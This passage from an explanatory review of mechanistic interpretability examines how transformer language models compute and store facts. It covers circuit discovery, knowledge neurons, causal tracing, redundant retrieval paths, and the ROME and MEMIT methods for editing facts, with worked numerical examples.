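With only one frequency, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the correct one. For 100 + 20 at frequency 14, the correct answer 7 scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies have equal weight, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores about 1.4.

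Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing parts of the network with the formula. They found 433 neurons that a simple expression in one frequency described well. When they replaced these neurons' activations with the values of the expressions, the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 3 percent, and accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 percent, which shows that the part the formula left unexplained was making the network's predictions worse. It is often hard to know whether the unexplained part of a model matters.

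The formula gives the right answer to every question in the task, including those left out of training, and it shows which weights carry out each step. Judged by how well we can predict its behaviour on arbitrary inputs, this network is about as well understood as any. But the explanation may not apply even to other networks that perform the same addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how training a two-layer network without attention from random weights reliably leads to this kind of solution.

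### Finding circuits with less labour

Analysing the adding network took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues thought that larger models would require automation. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated one step, the search for the connections that matter. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards, patching each connection in turn with the value from a prompt where the behaviour is absent. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection.

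Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and they covered all five types of component in the known circuit. But the results depended heavily on which prompts supplied the replacement values, and in one case even on the order in which the algorithm visited the connections. A person still has to choose the behaviour beforehand and work out afterwards what each surviving component does. Of the four questions about recall, ACDC can help with finding the components but not the rule.

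Another way to save labour is to train models that are easier to analyse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping the error low. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

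One of these circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the earliest MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (individual neurons and channels) and nine connections, few enough to draw in full.

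Another circuit predicted a failure that would be hard to guess from ordinary use. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. In a long list, that average should become too weak to register the nesting. Gao and colleagues tested long nested lists, and the model did start to close them with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence of understanding than the trick with the repeated name, because the prediction depends on a detail of the mechanism.

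Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they say that fully interpreting frontier models this way will be infeasible. They also trained small sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned mappings between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model then changed what the dense model wrote, but they call these results preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models used for comparison.

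### Components that compensate

All of these tests remove part of the model and check what stops working, but other parts can compensate for the loss. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads at once, they expected the model to fail, but its preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent because the backup heads had taken over. They guessed that the model had developed these backups because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

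McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour on factual recall in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output and let the later layers react. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer may also damage whatever depends on it.

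After an attention layer is removed, a later attention layer contributes more than it did before, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer lower it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite this measurement, which includes the change in the MLP layers as well as the effect of backup heads. If a layer adds 2 points to the logit of "baseball", removing it may therefore lower that logit by only 0.6.

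This compensation makes it harder to find where a fact comes from, though McGrath and colleagues point out that it is usually incomplete, so removing a component still gives some signal. Researchers can also measure direct effects in the undamaged model, or remove several components together, as the completeness test does. Both methods help, but the number of combinations to remove grows very quickly. It is unclear why networks compensate. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage, but they have not tested this.

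### Several circuits for one behaviour

A model with backups contains more than one way to reach the answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how severe this problem can be, using networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

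Méloux and colleagues found many subsets of the network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Several interpretations of each circuit's neurons fitted equally well. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under intervention. Each algorithm matched perfectly in several places. So even a perfect score on the usual tests did not establish which algorithm the network was using or where.

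*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds the same lack of uniqueness in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to toy networks. The paper argues that the differences between circuits are superficial. When the inputs varied but the task stayed the same, the search produced circuits with different parts that were functionally interchangeable. On this view, researchers have been finding several samples of a single mechanism.

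*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about its own circuits. It varied seven of the analyst's choices within defensible limits, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Both results can be true, because one comes from varying the inputs and the other from varying the method. The second is more worrying for research on recall, because different teams have used different patching methods and measures. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) offers some reassurance, finding that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. An explanation of how a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in France may therefore be closer to unique than one for the location of an obscure chapel.

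Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that does so, as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions. Suppose one circuit for the Eiffel Tower has the model retrieve "France" at the word "Tower", while another has it retrieve the country at the end of the prompt. Both might reproduce the answer perfectly, but they make different predictions about which weights someone would have to change to make the model say "Italy". For those who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that all have to agree.

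### Why facts are harder

Each behaviour explained so far follows one short rule. Induction heads can repeat any sequence, and the indirect-object circuit works for names that researchers picked at random. One description therefore covers every case, and it is easy to test because researchers can use the rule to predict what the model will do on new inputs.

Even in the sparse model's task that comes closest to recall, the answer is in the prompt. The model has to remember whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. Gao and colleagues believe that two attention heads copy the answer from the line where the program defined the variable. The circuit therefore has to fetch the answer, but it doesn't have to store it between prompts.

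Most facts, like the countries of a million landmarks, have to be recorded one by one. A model could still use the same attention heads to move the country to the end of the prompt for every landmark, and circuit analysis is well suited to finding such heads. But the stored associations themselves are much harder to explain, as a comparison with the adding network shows. Five frequencies and a formula are enough to produce all 12,769 of its answers. If those answers were random, recording them would take about 6.8 bits each, or 87,000 bits altogether, and explaining one would not help us explain the next.

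The adding network went through a stage like this for about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, when it memorised the roughly 3,800 sums it was given and did badly on all others. The rotation method formed over the next 8,000 passes, while the network gradually stopped relying on what it had memorised. In the final phase, a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers because the rotation method had made them unnecessary. Nanda and colleagues explained this method in detail. They did not explain how the network had stored the individual sums, except to say that they expected this information to be spread over many frequencies. A language model can't discard its memorised facts in the same way, since it has no formula to replace them.

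## Whether a fact has a place in the network

A language model has to store most facts separately, so they must be somewhere in its weights. Researchers have mostly looked in the MLP layers, which contain about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. There is fairly good evidence for the broad claim that facts are stored somewhere in the middle layers, but poor evidence for the narrower claim that a particular fact is stored in about four neurons.

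### MLP layers as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared an MLP layer with a neural memory, an earlier design that looks things up by similarity. In their notation, and without constant terms, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

This is the earlier MLP formula with new names. Each row of K is a key, the pattern that activates one neuron, and the matching row of V is its value, the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. A neural memory computes softmax(x · Kᵀ) · V. It compares x with every key, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. An MLP layer does the same, except that its function f doesn't make the weights sum to one.

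The comparison holds algebraically for any MLP layer, even an untrained one, so it takes experiments to find out what training puts into the keys and values. Geva and colleagues took a model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, trained on Wikipedia text, and picked ten neurons per layer at random. For each of these 160 neurons, they retrieved the 25 passages of training text that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the passages. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Most patterns in the lower nine layers concerned wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes". Patterns concerning topics, such as television shows, were more common in the upper layers. One neuron in layer 5 responded both to passages ending in the word "press" and to passages about the news media.

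These patterns are much broader than facts. A neuron for television shows may help the model predict "episode", but it can't supply the name of a particular show's star.

The values matched the keys only loosely. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with the residual stream, to see which word it favoured most. If a neuron stored a simple rule of the form "after this pattern, predict this word", that word should be the one that followed the passage that activated the neuron most. In the first ten layers this almost never happened. In the higher layers the two words agreed for up to 3.5 percent of neurons. Chance would give 0.0004 percent, so the agreement is real, but more than 96 percent of neurons don't fit the simple rule. (The lower layers may just use different directions for the same words, in which case this test would miss their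 contents.)

A typical passage also activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it. The exceptions were often common words such as "the" and "of". If this carries over to facts, "France" should come from the summed outputs of many neurons. Researchers still describe MLP layers as keys and values, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). There is nothing wrong with that description, but it gives no reason to expect one key for the Eiffel Tower with France as its value.

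### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the narrower claim that a handful of neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". The version they used has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. They gave each neuron the score

score = a ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt

where a is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is the slope of P. In other words, they raised the neuron from zero to its normal activation in small steps and added up how much each step helped. The integral works out to P(a) − P(0), which is the probability that the answer would lose if this one neuron fell silent.

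They kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the highest-scoring one. To remove neurons that respond to a particular wording, they then kept only those that recurred in most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact.

This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. The number is small because Dai and colleagues adjusted the second filter for each relation until the average fell between two and five. The overlaps between facts are more informative. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Some knowledge neurons therefore seem to be associated with the relation more than with any one fact.

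Setting the knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Changing neurons selected only for being highly active made almost no difference. The knowledge neurons also responded to new sentences from the web that expressed the fact. For the capital of Ireland, they were most active on sentences that called Dublin the capital and much less active on one that called it an iconic destination. A 29 percent cut takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, so other components must provide much of the support for the answer. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the neurons' values to favour a different answer, the model ranked that answer first 34.4 percent of the time.

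Niu, Liu and colleagues ran the same search on grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). In a sentence such as "Carl cures those horses", BERT has to prefer "those" to "that". The search found one neuron for singular words and one for plural words, in the same top layers as the neurons for facts. Grammar was about as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were.

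Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words such as "several" that were not used to find it. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which tends to appear with plural nouns but doesn't require them, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons track which words occur together, and they call the contents of MLP layers "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. In the tests they report, silencing the neurons changed the model's choice between the two forms in at most 5.2 percent of sentences.

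A model could keep both grammar and facts in its MLP neurons, so this result doesn't rule out that facts are there. The problem is that the search seems to find any neuron that pushes the output towards certain words. This may be partly because Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, where the model outputs the answer. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the equivalent position is "of" rather than "Tower". A neuron there could be helping to express a country that the model has already retrieved elsewhere.

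### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched every position and layer using causal tracing, a method that compares three kinds of run. The following example uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and invented probabilities.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher saves all the internal vectors and notes the probability of "France", say 60 percent.
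2. In the blurred run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of embeddings, so the model can hardly identify the landmark. The probability of "France" falls to, say, 5 percent.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved vector, such as the one at "Tower" after layer 15. The model computes everything after that as usual. The probability of "France" rises to, say, 30 percent.

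Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(France, clean) − P(France, blurred) = 60 − 5 = 55 points

indirect effect = P(France, restored) − P(France, blurred) = 30 − 5 = 25 points

Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of the vectors that can bring the answer back.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL got right. This is the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent, a total effect of a little under 19 points. The average indirect effects peaked at these values:

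| What they restored | Position | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole residual-stream vector at layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs from ten neighbouring layers | Last subject token | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs from ten neighbouring layers | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs from ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the prompt | about 8 points |

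Large effects at the end of the prompt were expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The effect at the end of the subject's name was a new finding. Restoring one vector there recovered nearly half of what the noise had destroyed, and the MLP layers contributed far more to this recovery than attention did.

Restoring a vector also restores the results of all earlier computation, so Meng and colleagues also tested the MLP layers themselves. They restored a vector at the last subject token but froze the MLP layers at that position in their blurred state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention did not have this effect. This suggests that the early vector identifies the subject but is of little use until the middle MLP layers have added something to it.

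On this basis, they proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, and didn't claim that each fact has its own layer.

The MLP result is coarser than the table suggests. Meng and colleagues explain in an appendix that restoring the output of one MLP layer at a time generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten in a row. Ten layers are about a fifth of the model's depth and contain some 200 million MLP weights. Causal tracing therefore provides some information about the route and narrows down the components, but it is far from identifying the rule that turns this name into this country.

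The same appendix reports similar maps for models with 334 million to 20 billion parameters. In the larger ones, attention in the first few layers also had a visible effect at the last subject token, and Meng and colleagues wondered whether attention might store some of the facts. A follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), found this early effect again with 501 facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. According to the paper, attention is probably assembling the tokens of the name there, before any lookup.

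Some facts did not fit the pattern, because the decisive word was the first in the name, not the last. It was "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric and "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. GPT-2 may have guessed a French city from the title "Madame", in which case its correct answer was not evidence that it had stored anything about her.

### How much the noise contributes

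Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They compared adding noise with swapping the subject, for example replacing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". The effect of the MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with the swap. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

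Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into a state that didn't occur in training, so that some components stop working normally. Their evidence is from the circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses between two names. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave the right name 58 percent of their attention. After noise on the repeated name, they gave 26 percent to the right name and 21 percent to the wrong one, as if they no longer worked properly. After a swap, they worked as usual but selected the other name. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that the results with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

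The two methods may also measure different things. Noise hides even the fact that the subject is a landmark, whereas substituting the Colosseum preserves this information and still gives the model a famous landmark in a European capital. Some of what the MLP layers restore after noise could be general information about the kind of subject, which helps the model produce "France" but isn't the stored fact.

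The result also depends on the measure used. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects and measured probabilities, the MLP effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens, but only 1.22 times when they measured the difference between two logits. When they used noise instead of swapped subjects and measured the logit difference, the ratio was 0.77, so the effects were larger at the middle tokens.

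Restoring many layers together also makes the peak look sharper. In the original setting, restoring ten MLP layers at once had a peak effect 1.59 times as large as the summed effects of ten separate restorations. The extra effect may be an artefact of the restored layers shielding one another from the noise. It could also be real, if the layers do something together that none of them does alone, but it would then be attributable only to the group.

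Niu and colleagues add that the separation between an early MLP site and a late attention site doesn't always appear. They didn't find it when they traced grammatical agreement, or for many of the facts they traced.

The middle MLP layers probably help retrieve facts when the model processes the end of the subject's name. The freezing test is hard to explain otherwise, though the sharp peak is less reliable evidence.

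### Several ways to the same fact

Causal tracing shows that restoring certain layers is enough to partly recover an answer. The tracing results could look much the same if other layers held full or partial copies of the fact. Testing for such copies requires removing layers and checking whether the model can still recall the fact.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, did this with two more recent open models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model they chose 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly with a single token.

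They first looked for the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the subject. They copied the subject's vectors from one layer into all higher layers, so that later layers could not change them, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. The earliest layer at which it did averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting from zero. In some cases it was as late as layer 15 or 20.

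Hochman and colleagues then tested which of the layers up to that point the model needs. For one prompt, "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they also ran the model with Bill Gates as the subject, which changes the answer from "German" to "English". Next they sent Merkel's vectors through only a few chosen layers, each of which received the output of the previous chosen layer, and gave the layers in between the vectors for Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the layers in between. At each step, the search skipped as many layers as it could while the answer stayed right, and the layers it did not skip formed what the researchers call a minimal path.

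Finally, they let the search continue past the point where the model would normally be finished, to see whether deeper layers could do the job too. It found a different path for 80.1 percent of the facts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. The averages were:

| | Llama, first path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, first path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, including the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
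| Last layer of the path | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Size of skip, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

For about a third of the facts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other also produced a working path.

The word "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6 percent of the first paths skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33.1 percent in Llama. Most of Llama's first paths therefore ran through every layer from the first to the last one needed. The redundancy is similar in both models.

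Often, no single vector contained everything the model needed, either. When Hochman and colleagues supplied the vector at the end of the first path to all higher layers, while the lower layers processed the other subject, Llama got 44.5 percent of facts wrong and Qwen 56.1 percent. In many cases, the model also had to carry information from the subject to the words after it at intermediate layers. About 15 percent of all paths needed this as early as the first layer, which surprised Hochman and colleagues because the model should not have computed the attribute by then.

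Feeding in another person's vectors could have shaped the paths, so the researchers repeated the search, this time giving each skipped layer the latest vector from the path. The first paths barely changed. The alternative paths stayed about as long but ended deeper, at layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen. The number of steps therefore seems to be a property of the task, while the depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the method.

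Hochman and colleagues point out that their search tries only some combinations of layers, so there may be many more paths. They also don't know whether the model ever uses the deeper paths in an ordinary run. These could be leftovers from training that work only when someone forces the model to use them. The prompts also limit what the results can show about the Eiffel Tower example. In most of them the relation comes before the subject, so information about which attribute to retrieve is already available when the model reaches the name. The few prompts with the opposite order showed no strong trend.

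They conclude that models store knowledge across several layers. Their results support distributed retrieval more than distributed storage. By their own account, a layer on the path may fetch the attribute, prepare the subject's vector so that a later layer can fetch it, or convert the result into a form the rest of the model can use. So even if six layers are necessary, only one of them might hold the fact. Two different paths can also share a layer, and that layer could hold the fact. Because the experiment skipped whole layers, attention and MLP together, it doesn't test whether the facts are in the MLPs.

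### What "stored here" can still mean

The safest claim is that in all three models, the early or middle layers at the subject's position usually do most of the retrieval, and that Llama and Qwen can then often leave the subject's vector unchanged. This is a good partial answer to the question about the route, and it would remain true even if the weights held five copies of the fact.

A stronger claim is that a particular layer stores the association between the Eiffel Tower and France. To support this, damage to the layer would have to remove the tower's country without affecting its other attributes or the countries of other landmarks. Losing the answer isn't enough, because damage to a layer that only assembles the tower's name would have the same effect. Even a layer that stores the association could be missed, because the model might still answer correctly using a copy stored elsewhere.

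The strongest version of the claim that a fact has a place in the network is that particular weights or neurons hold it. This could be false even if a single layer contains the fact. Meng and colleagues suggest treating the second matrix of an MLP layer as a linear associative memory, in which the key is the whole pattern of neuron activations. Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer has two neurons, which the Eiffel Tower activates at (2, 1) and the Trevi Fountain at (1, 2), and that the layer should add 5 to some entry of the residual stream for the tower and 4 for the fountain. The weights 2 and 1 do this, because 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 and 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. To change the tower's number to 8 and keep the fountain's at 4, the weights have to become 4 and 0. Changing one fact therefore changes both weights, and both facts depend on both weights. In a real layer with 6,400 neurons, a fact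 could be spread over millions of weights, each of which also helps to record many other facts.

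## What editing a fact shows about where it is stored

If particular weights store a fact, changing them should change the model's answers about it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues used this idea to test whether the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject, as causal tracing had suggested. They introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which writes a new fact into one matrix of one MLP layer. Their best-known edit changed the model's location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome.

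### Writing a fact into one matrix

ROME changes the second matrix, W, of an MLP layer, treating it as the linear associative memory described above. The neuron activations are the key k, and the layer's output is the value Wk. (Vectors are columns in this section, so the matrix comes first.) The algorithm has three steps.

1. Choose a key k* for the subject. The model first generates 50 short random beginnings. ROME puts each of them in front of "Eiffel Tower", records the neuron activations at "Tower", and takes the average.
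2. Find a value v* that produces the new answer. Starting from some vector, ROME adjusts it in small steps until the model answers "Rome" when that vector replaces the layer's output at "Tower". A second term in the search penalises changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The weights stay the same during this step.
3. Change W so that k* now gives v*.

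The last step uses the formula

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C = KKᵀ and the columns of K are the keys already in the memory. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the activations on a sample of Wikipedia text. The factor v* − Wk* is the gap between the value ROME wants and the value the layer gives now. Any other key k receives a share of that change:

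share(k) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The share for k* itself is 1. Of all the changes to W that make it map k* exactly to v*, this one causes the smallest total squared change in W's outputs for the keys used to compute C.

An invented example has two neurons and two outputs. The first output favours "Paris" and the second favours "Rome". C is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula. The rows of W are (5, 5) and (0, 0). The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), its current value is (5, 0), and v* is (0, 5). The edit therefore changes each key's value by (−5, +5) times that key's share.

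| Landmark | Key | Value before (Paris, Rome) | Share of the change | Value after (Paris, Rome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (5, 0) | 100% | (0, 5) |
| Louvre | (0, 1) | (5, 0) | 0% | (5, 0) |
| Arc de Triomphe | (0.6, 0.8) | (7, 0) | 60% | (4, 3) |

The edit doesn't affect the Louvre because the Louvre's key is at right angles to the tower's. The Arc de Triomphe stays in Paris, but Paris's lead over Rome shrinks from 7 to 1, and a second edit of this kind could change the Arc's location.

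With a realistic C, the formula changes the outputs for common keys less and those for unusual keys more. Suppose the two neurons tend to be active together, so that C has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The Arc de Triomphe, which activates both neurons, now gets only 20 percent of the change. The Louvre, which activates only one, gets minus 50 percent, meaning that its output moves in the opposite direction.

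"Rank one" means that every column of the change is a multiple of the same vector. In the largest GPT-2, 8,000 numbers specify the change (6,400 for the key side and 1,600 for the value side). But the change alters nearly all of the matrix's 10 million weights, so a successful edit is not evidence that the fact is stored in only a few of them.

### How well the edits work

Meng and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from merely saying it. A model that has only learned to repeat "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" should fail when the wording changes. On the project's web page, an edited GPT-J treats the tower as being in Rome when prompted about travelling there from Berlin, and suggests places in Rome when prompted about nearby sights.

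To test edits systematically, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduces CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns a much lower probability than to the true ones. Each record includes paraphrased prompts, whose answers should change with the edit, and prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The table gives the percentage of successes, including results for MEMIT, the method from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that inserts many facts together.

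| Model and method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one fact | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons, one fact | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME, one fact | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME, 10,000 facts | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 facts | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

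For single facts, ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures. Fine-tuning, which trains the layer on the new sentence, also changed the answers for many other subjects. Rewriting the few neurons that the knowledge-neuron search picks out had little effect. ROME's score for paraphrases slightly overstates its performance, because it counts any lead for the new answer, however small. That lead averaged 98 percentage points on the edited prompt but 63 on paraphrases.

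Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and position. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and peaked at layer 18 of 48, within the range identified by causal tracing. Edits to attention in late layers made the model repeat the new statement but did not generalise. Meng and colleagues took the agreement between the editing and tracing results as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

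ROME copes badly with many facts. On GPT-J it worked well up to ten edits and deteriorated from 32. MEMIT spreads each new fact over several layers, from 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the vector that the last of these layers should deliver at the end of the subject's name. It then works upwards, asking each layer for a roughly equal part of the required change. In each layer it uses

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

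where the columns of K₁ are the new facts' keys, those of R are the gaps between wanted and present values, and C₀ is the estimate of C multiplied by a large constant. ROME insists on delivering v* exactly, whereas MEMIT trades errors on new facts against disturbance to old ones. In the two-neuron example, with C₀ as the identity, the tower would get only 50 percent of the change and the Arc de Triomphe 30 percent. MEMIT also inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, with a success rate of 97.2 percent on the edited prompts.

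These results are good evidence that middle MLP layers can work as an associative memory, since a formula derived from that idea produces thousands of usable edits. It is harder to establish whether training stored the tower's original location this way.

### Editing works where the fact does not seem to be

Averages over many facts can hide a mismatch between tracing and editing in individual ones, so Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two fact by fact. They traced 652 CounterFact facts, all of which GPT-J completed correctly, through the model's 28 layers. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. If editing works by replacing what a layer stores, it should work better on facts whose tracing effect is strong at the edited layer.

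Hase and colleagues found that a fact's tracing effect was a poor predictor of how well editing that fact would work. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and the tracing effect explained 1.6 percent. Together they explained 94.8 percent.

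A ceiling effect may partly explain this result. ROME's average score was above 96 percent in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The last layer's lower score probably accounts for much of the 94.7 percent. But the result also held for success on paraphrases or similar subjects, for GPT-2 XL, and for other editing methods.

Hase and colleagues also tried to make editing resemble tracing more closely. Instead of putting the tower in Italy, one can ask for

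- whatever the model answers when noise hides the subject;
- a lower probability for the true answer, which amounts to erasing the fact;
- a higher probability for the true answer;
- the true answer even when noise hides the subject, which is what tracing tries to restore.

They tested all of these with four editing methods, including MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. Across all combinations, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation. It helped most in the last case, which has little practical use. The failure on erasure is the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help most when removing it.

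Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, that some of them happen to do so, and that an edit at another layer overrides what they add. This is close to Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact equally well. If that is right, we shouldn't expect tracing to reveal the best middle layer to edit. But ROME also succeeded well outside the middle layers, so its success doesn't confirm what tracing found. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other positions. They tested only two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters.

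Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, propose how an edit could work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. They start with activation patching along a single direction. A small invented example shows how this method can mislead.

Suppose that a layer's activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but W ignores it. The second would push the answer towards "Paris" if it were active, but it is 0 for both landmarks. A researcher patches only the diagonal direction, in which both numbers increase together, from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. This adds 1 to each number, so (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and the model says that the Colosseum is in Paris. The patch changes the answer by activating the second number, a dormant pathway that never varies in normal runs, so the diagonal only seems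 to carry the landmark's location.

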